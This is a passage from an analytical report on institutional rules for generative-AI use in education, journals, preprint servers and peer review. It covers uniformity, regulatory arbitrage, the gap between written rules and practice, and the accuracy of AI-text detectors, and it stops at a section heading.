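The most common argument for uniform rules is that they are clearer, but this supports explicit rules more than shared ones. The universities in Poudyal's study all reached the same verdict only when the assignment itself banned AI. A university that set its own explicit default would also give its students an answer, even if a nearby university set the opposite default. Shared rules are clearer than separate ones mainly for people who answer to several institutions at once.

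Equal treatment is a stronger reason. Two pupils in neighbouring districts can hand in the same AI-assisted essay and receive a zero in one and credit in the other. Different assignment purposes could justify that, but it is hard to defend if it depends on which district had time to write a policy. Harrison and colleagues expect well-resourced districts to hire consultants and train teachers, while others rely on vendors' claims or avoid AI altogether. Statewide minimum standards would narrow that gap only if the state also paid for training, because a poor district can copy a policy but may be unable to carry it out.

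Uniformity also saves work. Without it, each of Ohio's more than 600 school districts would have to work out how student-privacy law applies to a chatbot. But a voluntary model policy saves most of that work too, so this is a stronger argument for templates and shared vetting of tools, as in Utah, than for a mandate.

### The case against, and what experiments need

Critics of uniform rules object first that such rules can fit local conditions poorly. A New York bill would prohibit most classroom AI below ninth grade, with limited exceptions. This would apply one age limit to every school and subject, ignoring the differences between tasks that supporters of delegation in universities emphasize. The objection is strongest for rules about learning tasks and weakest for data protection, because pupils' records need much the same care everywhere.

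A common standard can also be wrong, and a statute is hard to revise. One state official told Harrison and colleagues that "in six months, everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete". North Carolina updated its guidance 20 times in two years, faster than any legislature could revise a statute. Oklahoma's act may contain a mistake. It requires an educator to review AI output before the school uses it in instruction or feedback, yet it also permits tools that give pupils AI feedback directly. An educator cannot review a chatbot tutor's replies before the pupil sees them, so a literal reading would rule out the tutor. The State Board of Education can resolve the conflict by issuing rules, but until it does, cautious districts may avoid such tools.

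The third objection is that uniformity ends experimentation. In a 1932 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

Variation alone does not produce that benefit. Suppose 100 districts must choose between two AI-use rules. One rule would bring each district 10 points of benefit a year and the other none, but nobody knows which is which.

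| Arrangement over five years | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| The state picks one rule at random for all districts and keeps it | 2,500 |
| Half the districts adopt each rule and nobody compares them | 2,500 |
| Half adopt each, and all switch to the better rule after one year | 4,500 |
| Half adopt each, but the results take three years | 3,500 |
| Results arrive after one year, but only half of the districts with the worse rule switch | 3,500 |

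Without a comparison, diversity has the same average result as a blind mandate and only spreads the risk, because the mandate would bring either 5,000 points or nothing. The extra 2,000 points in the third row are only possible if someone measures the outcomes and shares them quickly, and districts act on them. The better rule must also be better everywhere. If one rule suits cities and the other suits rural areas, a rural district gains little from a city's results.

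Even when sharing works, districts may not want to go first. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that politicians have reason to let others risk a new policy and then copy what succeeds. If every district waits, there is nothing to copy. A state can avoid this by running a trial that assigns different rules to comparable districts, which would also give clearer results than comparing districts that chose their own rules. The state can therefore direct policy centrally and still experiment, as long as it does not impose one rule before it has any evidence.

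State trials so far have mostly tested products. In 2023–24, Indiana paid for 112 schools with more than 45,000 students to try an AI platform of their choice, which makes it hard to say what any one platform achieved. Louisiana required independent research in its pilots of reading and mathematics tools and expanded the ones with promising results, so it met all three conditions. But that research tested whether a tutoring program works, so it cannot show whether pupils learn more under a rule that requires permission for AI use or one that requires disclosure.

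The laws that require policies do little to produce evidence on outcomes. Tennessee collects districts' policies and enforcement methods, which would help researchers compare them, but it does not require districts to report outcomes. Harrison and colleagues recommend common measures, shared research questions and reporting templates so that districts' results can be compared. A Utah bill proposed a five-year trial period for education technology in which a tool could spread statewide only after an independent evaluation and the legislature's approval.

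Maryland set its deadlines in the wrong order. School districts had to have AI policies in place around September 2026, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026). The statewide group that the same law created to study AI in schools did not appear to have met by then, and its first report is due in December 2027, more than a year after the districts' deadline.

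## What differing rules cost, and when people choose the laxer one

Pupils who have to follow their district's AI policy bear a compliance burden, meaning the time, worry and lost help involved in working out which rule applies and obeying it. Authors who can choose between journals bear some of that burden too, but they may reduce it through arbitrage, by choosing a journal with laxer rules. Undergraduates are in between, since they can choose some of their courses but not the university's conduct rules.

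### What overlapping regulators cost companies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured how American companies' costs change when several federal agencies oversee the same issue. They tested whether fragmentation lowers costs, by letting companies steer towards the most lenient agency, or raises them, because the agencies' demands duplicate or contradict each other.

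Kalmenovitz and colleagues used text from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, between 1994 and 2019. They used software to sort the text into 100 topics, such as health insurance, and measured each agency's share of the text on each topic. Their index builds on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the shares. The sum is 1 if one agency writes everything on a topic and 0.25 if four agencies write a quarter each (4 × 0.25²), so a lower sum means more fragmentation. To score each company, they weighted the topics by how much of its annual report dealt with them.

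Across 60,573 company-years, more fragmented oversight was associated with higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. It also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small companies more likely to leave. The effects on a typical company were modest. In the 2022 draft of the paper, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation added about one cent of overhead per dollar of assets and lowered the next year's productivity by about 3 per cent of a standard deviation. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for the amount of regulation.

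They also separated duplication from contradiction. The harm was significantly weaker where agencies wrote documents together, and agencies that do this are unlikely to contradict each other. Inconsistent demands therefore seem to harm companies more than repeated ones. Some companies may still have gained by courting a lenient agency, but on average the harm outweighed any such gains.

The finding about inconsistency applies best to AI-use rules. An author who has to declare AI use to both a funder and a journal loses a few minutes writing the same sentence twice. A student whose two courses have opposite rules has to remember which is which, and a mistake can hurt her grade. The disadvantage of being small also applies. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over its sales, but a student has no such department. The universities Mehreen and colleagues studied had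 a median of six documents from four offices, and reading them takes as long for someone who uses AI once a term as for someone who uses it daily.

The size of the effects on companies does not carry over to academic work. Several agencies may regulate the same company activity at once, whereas a history essay usually falls under one instructor's rule. Rules conflict over a single piece of work mostly when it is submitted to two places, such as a thesis chapter that is also a journal article. The burden on students is largely time and anxiety, which company accounts don't record.

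### Students and teachers under several rules

Students whose courses have different AI rules sometimes lose track of them. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in academic writing, found that some participants misremembered a course's policy or confused it with another course's. One thought that pasting in AI-generated text was acceptable because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas.

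In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of a liberal arts college, students were frustrated that policies differed across courses, and one suggested a policy for the whole school or department. Others opposed uniform rules because AI is more useful in some subjects. A single rule would reduce confusion but fit some courses badly.

Inconsistent rules can also stop students from using help that their instructor permits. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* draws on interviews with 13 computing instructors in mid-2025 and a survey of 169. One instructor, who teaches algorithms, had to keep telling students that using ChatGPT was not cheating in her class. She said they were "scared to use ChatGPT in front of me" because other classes banned it. The researchers call this problem "policy crosswinds", which arise when institutions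 give little firm guidance and each course sets its own rules.

Only 26 per cent of the surveyed instructors said that institutional constraints or policies had helped them bring AI into their teaching. None of the 13 interviewees described a course policy that distinguished paid from free tools, or chatbots from the AI built into code editors and web search. A student could therefore break a ban without realizing it by accepting her editor's suggestions. The survey went out through mailing lists and personal contacts, so its percentages describe the people who replied, not computing instructors in general.

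Inconsistency among teachers also causes problems for the teachers themselves. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on computing assessment, describes colleagues in one department who took opposite positions and had no departmental rule to reconcile them. One instructor who had moved assessment into class and one-to-one meetings felt that others saw this as distrust of students.

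The wording of a rule may also affect how much work it causes. Mehreen and colleagues showed their 20 students and 20 instructors nine rules that recur in university documents and asked each person to choose three or four to discuss. The table gives five of the rules.

| Rule, in brief | What instructors described | What students described |
|---|---|---|
| Ask your instructor before using AI | Many requests to answer, which one thought impractical with 200 students | Reluctance to ask and draw attention to themselves |
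| Do not generate any content with AI | Colleagues spending much time finding, discussing and reporting breaches, and some students denying AI use when confronted | Ignoring the ban where nobody seemed to enforce it |
| Passing off AI content as your own is dishonest | Nine of the 20 chose to discuss it | Hiding AI use, and expecting a lower mark for admitting it |
| Disclose AI use | Statements that are easy to check but often say too little | The easiest rule to follow |
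| You answer for errors in AI output | Marking the work as submitted, whoever made the error | Accepting responsibility and checking the output |

In Mehreen and colleagues' classification, only disclosure and responsibility for errors had constructive effects on students. They conclude that a rule worded as a threat encourages concealment, while one worded as a responsibility encourages openness. The interviews make this plausible but can't separate the effect of wording from other influences. For example, one student who found disclosure easy had an instructor who encouraged AI use, which may have mattered more than the syllabus wording. A firmer test would give similar classes the same rule in different words.

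Both groups chose disclosure most often (13 of 20 instructors and 12 of 20 students). But earlier research cited by Gu and Santo also found students unsure what they could tell instructors and teaching assistants without risking a penalty, because course rules differed and were poorly explained.

### A model of choosing a venue

People who can choose their rule-maker may avoid some of this burden. Suppose a venue (a journal, a course or a website) is worth V to someone. Complying with its AI rule costs C, in time or in help forgone. The penalty for a breach is F, and p is the chance that someone catches it. The venue's net worth is then:

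net worth = V − C − pF

Someone who complies fully pays C and has no penalty to fear, leaving aside false accusations. Someone who ignores the rule saves C but risks pF. A person who weighs only these costs will pick the cheaper option, so the burden of the rule, B, is whichever of C and pF is smaller. If M is the cost of moving, the person leaves a strict venue for a lax one when:

B(strict) − B(lax) > V(strict) − V(lax) + M

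In this example, which uses invented numbers, a chatbot has drafted most of an author's paper. Publishing in the strict journal is worth 100 hours of work to her, but the journal bans AI drafting, and rewriting the paper herself would take 30 hours. If she breaks the rule, she has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and losing the equivalent of 100 hours, which is an average loss of 20. Publishing in the lax journal is worth 90 hours to her. That journal requires only a declaration, which takes 2 hours, and reformatting the paper for it takes 3.

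| Invented case | Strict journal | Lax journal | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 − 20 = 80 | 90 − 2 − 3 = 85 | Lax journal |
| The lax journal is worth only 70 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 70 − 2 − 3 = 65 | Strict journal, breaking its rule |
| She thinks both journals want only a declaration | 100 − 2 = 98 | 90 − 2 − 3 = 85 | Strict journal, by mistake |
| The strict journal never checks | 100 − 0 = 100 | 90 − 2 − 3 = 85 | Strict journal, breaking its rule |
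| The strict journal catches half of all breaches | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 − 2 − 3 = 85 | Lax journal |
| The strict journal never checks, but she obeys rules on principle | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 − 2 − 3 = 85 | Lax journal |

Arbitrage therefore needs venues that are close substitutes, people who know the rules, and a real difference in enforcement. If the other numbers stay the same, the author leaves once her chance of getting caught passes 15 per cent; below that, she stays and breaks the rule. Even if two journals had identical bans, authors could move from one that checked to one that didn't, so making the written rules alike would not end arbitrage.

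An unenforced rule gives a purely self-interested person no reason to leave. In the interviews by Mehreen and colleagues, one student recalled a course that banned AI-generated content without any apparent consequences, and another had seen classmates break such rules and get better grades. Students like these have little to gain from looking for a more permissive section. The last row of the table shows the exception, where an unenforced ban may drive away the people who would have obeyed it while the rest stay.

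School pupils can rarely switch to a school with laxer AI rules, because moving is too great a burden on their families. University students can sometimes choose between courses, but the strictest rules may apply to introductory courses, which beginners can't skip. In *Editrail* (2026), a paper on software that shows how students used AI in their code, eight instructors of introductory courses banned AI and 12 allowed it with conditions, while none of the advanced courses had a ban.

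Researchers can switch between journals more easily, but most of those in Oxford University Press's survey were unsure what they should disclose, so many could not compare journals' rules accurately. Enforcement is also weak, and AI-written text has increased similarly in journals with and without AI policies.

Subreddits may come closest to meeting the conditions for people to choose a laxer rule. Their rules are public, moderators can delete posts, and users can easily post in another community. Someone whose AI-generated picture breaks the rules of one art subreddit can post it on r/aiArt. This arbitrage may suit everyone, because the moderators who banned the picture wanted it to go elsewhere.

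### Following the strictest rule instead

People who face several rules may instead follow the strictest. The political scientist David Vogel called a similar pattern in regulation the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers could not ignore such a large market, and once they had designed cars to meet its limits, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. A strict rule can spread if the market it covers is too big to give up and making two versions of a product costs more than making one.

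An author who does not yet know which journal will accept her paper is in a similar position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping a log of her AI use while she writes takes two hours, and reconstructing one later takes ten. The log is worth keeping if the chance that a journal will ask for it is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, leaving it until later would take three hours on average, compared with two for the log. If one of the largest publishers asked for logs, that chance could rise enough to change authors' habits. Most researchers in the Oxford survey did not keep records of AI use during their research.

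The students who avoided ChatGPT in the algorithms class seem to have followed the strictest rule they knew. In Sabourin's data, 57 per cent of syllabuses with an AI statement banned AI throughout in fall 2023. A student taking five such courses at random had about a 99 per cent chance of meeting at least one blanket ban (1 − 0.427⁵). By fall 2025 only 23 per cent had such a ban, but the chance was still about 73 per cent (1 − 0.77⁵). A student who applied the strictest of her five rules to every course would usually give up AI altogether, even if the other four instructors allowed it.

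Following the strictest rule everywhere can protect a student's learning, but it can also remove help that an instructor deliberately provided. It works only if obeying that rule also satisfies the others. A full declaration of AI use would satisfy most journals, but some open-source projects require a commit label that other projects forbid. Avoiding AI everywhere would also fail in the 8 per cent of Sabourin's fall 2025 courses that required AI for some work.

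### What happened when arXiv tightened its rules

The preprint server arXiv tightened its rules several times between October 2025 and October 2026, which makes it possible to check whether people moved elsewhere. Only one of these changes has a published test of whether they did, and it governed who may submit rather than AI use itself. In most fields, new submitters had long been able to qualify with an institutional email address. From 10 December 2025 in mathematics, and from 21 January 2026 elsewhere, they also needed to have written an earlier paper in the field. Everyone else needed an endorsement from an established author. ArXiv made the change after a surge of low-quality submissions.

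Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, counted first-time submitters each week in 143 subject categories from July 2024 to April 2026. After the change, the number of newcomers relative to total submissions fell by about 13 per cent. It fell by 49 per cent in both quantitative biology and economics and by 21 per cent in computer science. It also fell by about 6 per cent in physics and mathematics, but those drops could be due to chance. Wang attributes the differences to newcomers finding an endorser more easily in fields where researchers have many co-authors. This does not explain why mathematics barely changed, since mathematicians have few co-authors.

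To find out where biologists were going instead of arXiv, Wang looked at bioRxiv, a biology preprint server that had not changed its submission rules. First-time submitters to arXiv's quantitative biology section fell from 3.3 to 1.5 a day, while submissions to bioRxiv rose from 178.2 to 202.1 a day. Wang concluded that newcomers had moved from arXiv to bioRxiv.

The numbers support only a weak version of that conclusion. ArXiv lost 1.8 newcomers a day, while bioRxiv gained 23.9 submissions a day. Even if every missing newcomer had moved to bioRxiv and submitted one paper, they would account for less than 8 per cent of the rise. The rest must have come from something else, such as ordinary growth or AI-assisted writing. The bioRxiv figure also covers all submissions, not just those from newcomers.

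Wang's comparison makes a general slump in biology an unlikely reason for the fall at arXiv. But some of the missing authors may have given up or found an endorser later instead of moving to another server. Wang proposes that future research match authors across servers, which would show how many moved.

ArXiv next limited how often people may submit. Boboris (2026) announced the limit on 1 October 2026 in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reporting 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and almost 9,000 resulting support tickets. The limit is two papers a month, according to the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), and applies only to the person who submits a paper. Telescoper expected large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors taking turns could post ten papers a month.

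Submissions rose 4.4 per cent in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The average monthly rise over the previous two years was about 2.8 per cent. The author cap did not visibly reduce the total, but one month without a comparison group can't show what would have happened without it. Some authors may have posted their extra papers elsewhere, and others may have taken turns submitting, as telescoper predicted. A team that can take turns has little reason to leave, so the cap probably affects people who work alone the most.

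The one-year suspension that arXiv announced in May is closer to an AI-use rule. CERN Courier (2026) calls it a "one-strike rule". The penalty is heavy, but authors can largely avoid it by checking their references and deleting any chatbot remarks left in the text. Because these steps are easy, the suspension gives careful authors little reason to move elsewhere.

Careless authors might have more reason to choose a laxer server if they expected arXiv to catch them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. It also quotes Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, who praised the ban's aim but questioned its punitive approach.

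ArXiv's October 2025 rule on computer-science review articles and position papers could also lead authors to post elsewhere, since these papers must now pass peer review first. In the model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI summaries of research, reviewers may reject careful papers that disagree with an AI's mistaken conclusion. A server that accepts only reviewed work would then exclude those papers too, so readers are more likely to get a summary that repeats the AI's mistake.

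### Testing for arbitrage elsewhere

Machine-learning conferences would be difficult to test in the same way. ICLR required authors to declare even grammar help for its 2026 meeting, while NeurIPS exempted editing in 2025. But a declaration takes minutes, and waiting for another conference can take months, so few authors would choose a conference for its declaration rule. Submission numbers also depend on deadlines and the growth of the field. A better test would follow the same authors before and after one conference tightened its rule.

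Creators often don't need to choose between commercial platforms, because they can post the same song or video on several. A strict rule may affect where they earn money more than where they publish. Medium, for example, excludes AI writing from its paid programme, but a writer can still post it there and sell it elsewhere. Gao and colleagues compared the rules of 40 platforms but did not follow creators between them, so their study can't show how often this happens.

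Sabourin's figures have a similar limit for students, because they count syllabuses and not enrolments. A researcher could compare enrolment in two sections of the same course before and after one instructor relaxed the AI rule. The researcher would need to allow for timetables and how generously each instructor marks, and to check whether students saw the syllabus before they enrolled, since otherwise they could hardly have chosen a section for its AI rule.

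## What the rules leave unsupervised

An author who expects no checks can still submit to a strict journal and ignore its AI rule, so published rules are a poor guide to what authors do. Sociologists call a lasting gap between an institution's formal rule and its practice "decoupling." *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organizations might leave such a gap open.

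They argue that organizations depend on governments, funders and clients, who expect them to have certain rules and departments. Having these brings support even if they do nothing for the work itself. For example, a firm may put up "No Smoking" signs mainly to avoid a charge of negligence. Rules adopted for outsiders often fit daily work badly, and strict inspection would expose the misfit. So managers inspect little, leave staff to use their judgement and assume good faith. Organizations in the same field can then have very similar rules but quite different practices.

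A journal that adopts ICMJE's wording on AI immediately meets outsiders' expectations, whereas checking every manuscript would take time and might reveal many breaches. But a journal that does not check may lack the means, and most AI-use rules are less than four years old, so some institutions may not have started checking yet. The theory fits best where an institution could check and chooses not to.

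### Rules that authors and reviewers do not follow

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether journals' rules change what authors write. They examined 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations, and the 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. They found that about 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy at the other 1,529 journals.

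They estimated the amount of AI text from adjectives, because AI systems use some adjectives far more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human abstracts, 11 per cent of AI-written ones and 3 per cent of all the abstracts from one month. If α is the AI-written share, then:

0.03 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.11

This gives an α of 0.2, or 20 per cent. He and Bu chose the α that best fitted the frequencies of all the adjectives in a group of abstracts. The result describes the group and cannot show whether a particular paper contains AI text.

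The estimated share rose from 2023, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. Three other methods also showed a rise: a list of 110 typical AI words, a comparison with the word frequencies expected from 2021 and 2022, and the online detector ZeroGPT. Their results correlated with the main estimate at 0.94, 0.98 and 0.66, respectively. These correlations are weaker evidence for the estimate than they appear, because any two series that stay flat until 2022 and then climb will correlate strongly.

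He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that wrote its rule in December 2024 therefore counts as having one throughout, which could hide a real effect. By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of them from the group without a policy, so the two groups were also becoming more alike. In addition, 99 per cent of the policies allowed AI if authors declared it. Such a rule is not meant to reduce AI text, so equal growth in both groups is not evidence that authors broke it. The method also cannot distinguish permitted polishing from AI drafting.

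He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1 per cent) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025, but the estimated share of AI text was then roughly 17 per cent, about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all journals that had one, so there is little sign that the policies prompted authors to disclose.

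The ratio of 40 to one overstates rule-breaking. Some authors had no rule to follow, some did not have to declare grammar corrections, and some may have declared their AI use in a cover letter that readers never see. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 per cent of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals. That is far more than 0.1 per cent, but in surveys 50 to 76 per cent of researchers report using AI, so most authors who use it still do not seem to declare it.

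Peer reviewers at ICML's 2026 meeting had a clearer obligation, because each had agreed either to a ban on language models or to a rule permitting some uses. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed them anonymously afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) and received 1,486 responses. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5 per cent reported using a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent reported at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

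The ban still had an effect. Under the permissive rule, 91.5 per cent of reviewers used a language model, four times the share under the ban, although reviewers' previously stated preferences explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers and reviewers to a rule at random. The commercial detector Pangram classed 52.2 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0 per cent under the permissive rule. The choice of rule made almost no difference to the conference's acceptance rate (27.0 against 26.5 per cent).

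An institution can also leave a rule unenforced and still end up punishing people under it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Since 2023, applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. Yet the commercial detector GPTZero classed at least one of the five essays as mainly AI-written for 56 per cent of the 2025 applicants. It had flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, so false positives cannot explain much of that figure.

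The admissions office did not screen essays or pursue breaches, although commercial detectors were available. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. Isley and colleagues then asked admissions officers to rate a set of essays and guess which ones AI had written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have identified the AI essay about 70 per cent of the time. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, about a third of which GPTZero did not class as AI-written.

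An honest applicant whose prose sounded artificial could therefore lose out without being accused or given a chance to reply. Meyer and Rowan described a similar arrangement, with a formal rule for outsiders and private judgement behind it. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results, so measuring such a gap can prompt an institution to act.

### Wording that hides a policy's function

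A policy's vocabulary can also give outsiders a false picture of what it does. Illingworth searched on 16 February 2026 for the public AI policies of 163 British institutions that can award degrees, and found 96. For each policy Illingworth calculated a framing ratio:

framing ratio = detection words / (detection words + education words)

The 34 detection words included "misconduct" and "penalty", and the 43 education words included "learning", "guidance" and "support". A policy with ten detection words and 40 education words would score 0.2. The average was 0.215, and because scores were this low, 86 per cent of the policies counted as mainly educational.

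Of the 19 policies that Illingworth also read closely, five were genuinely educational, two were balanced, and eight were mainly about detecting and punishing misuse. The other four used the language of education but served mostly to enforce compliance. Loughborough University's policy scored 0.364, within the education range, but it consists mainly of a four-step procedure in which students save the AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the tool and reference it. Illingworth interprets the resulting record as evidence for a possible misconduct case.

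The count fails partly because universities use words such as "learning" and "guidance" in all kinds of contexts, so a page headed "Guidance on penalties" would gain a point for education. A policy's place on the university's website was a better clue to its focus. Of seven policies placed within misconduct procedures, six were mainly about detection. In every case Illingworth examined, the misconduct procedures were older than the AI policy.

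Illingworth chose the 19 for variety and coded them alone, so five out of 19 is not an estimate for the whole sector. The judgement about function is also based on the text, not on how staff apply it. The same procedure may protect a student as well as expose her, since she can use saved drafts to defend herself against a false accusation. British students do not seem to see a clear message either. In a 2026 survey, 37 per cent agreed that their institution encouraged AI use and 36 per cent disagreed.

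Outsiders cannot judge the policies of the other 67 institutions. Illingworth found no public policy at 28 of them, and the web addresses for the remaining 39 no longer led to one. Some of these institutions may keep their rules behind a student login, where applicants and researchers cannot read them.

### Stages with few rules

Rules are thinnest at the stages of work where outsiders see least. Abulibdeh and colleagues compared the public AI policies of 11 medical journals, which they chose to cover leading, open-access and regional titles. (They count *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS ONE* as one.)

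| Subject | Explicit rule | Implied by outside guidance | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an author | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Help with writing | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Figures and images | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Peer review | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The sample is small, and some of the coding may be out of date. For example, it records ICMJE as not addressing peer review, but ICMJE's current recommendations restrict what reviewers may upload. The pattern is still plausible, because a journal can check the title page for an AI author but cannot watch reviewers work.

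Of the seven journals with a rule on peer review, three prohibit reviewers from using AI, three allow it under conditions and one restricts it. Most such rules are about confidentiality, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found little advice on how an editor should treat a review that AI helped to write. They also found few rules for the AI tools that editors have begun using to sort and screen manuscripts.

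A newer problem is that AI can identify anonymous reviewers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020, without a list of candidates or access to the web. The model named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. Rules on writing and reviewing with AI would not obviously cover an author who uses a chatbot to find out who rejected her paper.

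Data analysis gets less attention than writing, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, although their table has no separate row for it. Some large publishers ask authors to describe AI-written analysis code, but a description doesn't show that anyone has checked the code. If a researcher asks an AI tool to clean a dataset and it silently drops 12 unusual patients, she can accurately name the tool and its version, but neither she nor the reviewers will know about the missing patients unless someone compares the data before and after.

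Images are easier for readers to inspect, but altered images can also get past reviewers. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of casts from the airways of a man who had inhaled smoke from a forest fire. The authors had used an AI tool to move the ruler in the picture and had not disclosed this at submission. A reader pointed out on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research, that the numbers on the ruler were out of order, and the journal retracted the item at the authors' request. It was the journal's first retraction since 2020.

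Many rules also assume that people use AI separately and deliberately, but ordinary software now includes it. ICML's *LLM Policy* bans language models under its stricter rule but makes an exception for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Without that exception, almost any reviewer who looked something up might break the ban. But a reviewer could also let a grammar checker rewrite whole paragraphs and call the use inadvertent, which the organizers would have trouble disproving.

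AI agents pose a different problem for disclosure rules. Given a single instruction, an agent might search the literature, run an analysis and write a first draft, making dozens of choices that the instruction does not mention. A log of those choices would be far more useful to a reviewer than the prompt that some journals request. Some open-source projects already forbid unsupervised agents, but none of Poudyal's 15 student cases involves an agent that completes the coursework, and the medical journals' table has no row for agents.

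### What detectors can prove in 2026

Detection software used to be the standard example of a tool that leads to false accusations. *Who Wrote This* (2026) recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors, now three years old, that wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 essays by people who had learned English as a second language. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors.

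Current tools are much better at recognizing AI wording in English. Desai and colleagues tested detectors and general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram's latest version and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by humans, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the other models in the test did about as well.

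By a standard rule of thumb, the true error rate could be as high as 3 divided by 9,687, or about 0.03 per cent, even though no errors were found in 9,687 texts. At that rate, a large university that checked 100,000 human essays might accuse about 30 honest students. That is far fewer than the thousands of AI-written essays it might catch, but each of those students would need a way to clear their name.

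It is harder to determine whether the AI wording broke a rule. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. When the researchers had an AI model improve the prose of human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the older ones and 80 per cent of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent respectively.

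Suppose 1,000 students submit essays, of whom 600 used no AI, 300 had it polish their wording, and 100 had it write everything. At its rates for the older abstracts, Pangram would flag about 193 of the polished essays and 97 of the fully AI-written ones, or 290 in total. How strongly a flag suggests misconduct depends on whether the university allows AI polishing.

| University's rule | Flagged essays that break it |
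|---|---|
| No AI wording at all | 290 |
| AI may polish but not draft | 97 |
| Any AI use allowed if disclosed | Depends on who disclosed it |

Under the middle rule, two-thirds of the flagged students did nothing wrong. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. Their polishing was fairly heavy, since they asked for at least some rewriting and not just grammar corrections. They also tested published abstracts rather than student essays, and used an earlier version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did.

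Newer models can partly distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI drafted. Desai and colleagues asked them to judge who had the ideas as well as who wrote the prose. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized human ideas in AI-written prose 99.3 per cent of the time and AI ideas in fully AI-written texts 89.2 per cent of the time. At those rates, it would wrongly attribute the ideas to AI in about two of the 300 polished essays and correctly attribute them to AI in about 89 of the 100 drafted ones.

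That is a large improvement, but in most of the test documents, the ideas came clearly from either a person or an AI. When a student argues with a chatbot for an hour and then writes up the result, the ideas belong clearly to neither. A disciplinary panel would also have to decide how much to trust a model's assessment of where an idea came from.

A low score proves much less than a high one. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text so that detectors miss it, and fewer than 4 per cent were still flagged. If the 100 students in the example had used it, Pangram would have caught at most a handful of them while still flagging 193 who had only polished their own work. Detectors may since have improved against humanizers, but a university that relies on a detector should expect to catch mainly students who don't disguise their AI-written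 text.

The evidence also comes mostly from English. Desai and colleagues left other languages out of their test of false alarms because some of the texts might have been machine-translated. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages, and another flagged a third of human student reports and essays. These detectors are weaker than the best commercial tools, but a university without a Kazakh detector could easily download them. Second-language writers of English may now be less likely to be wrongly flagged than in 2023, since Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

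Peer review has similar problems. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tests whether detectors could handle reviews with different amounts of human input, and its title states the conclusion. ICLR nevertheless announced that it would reject papers that made extensive, undisclosed use of language models, which requires someone to decide what counts as extensive.

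### Checks that do not depend on style

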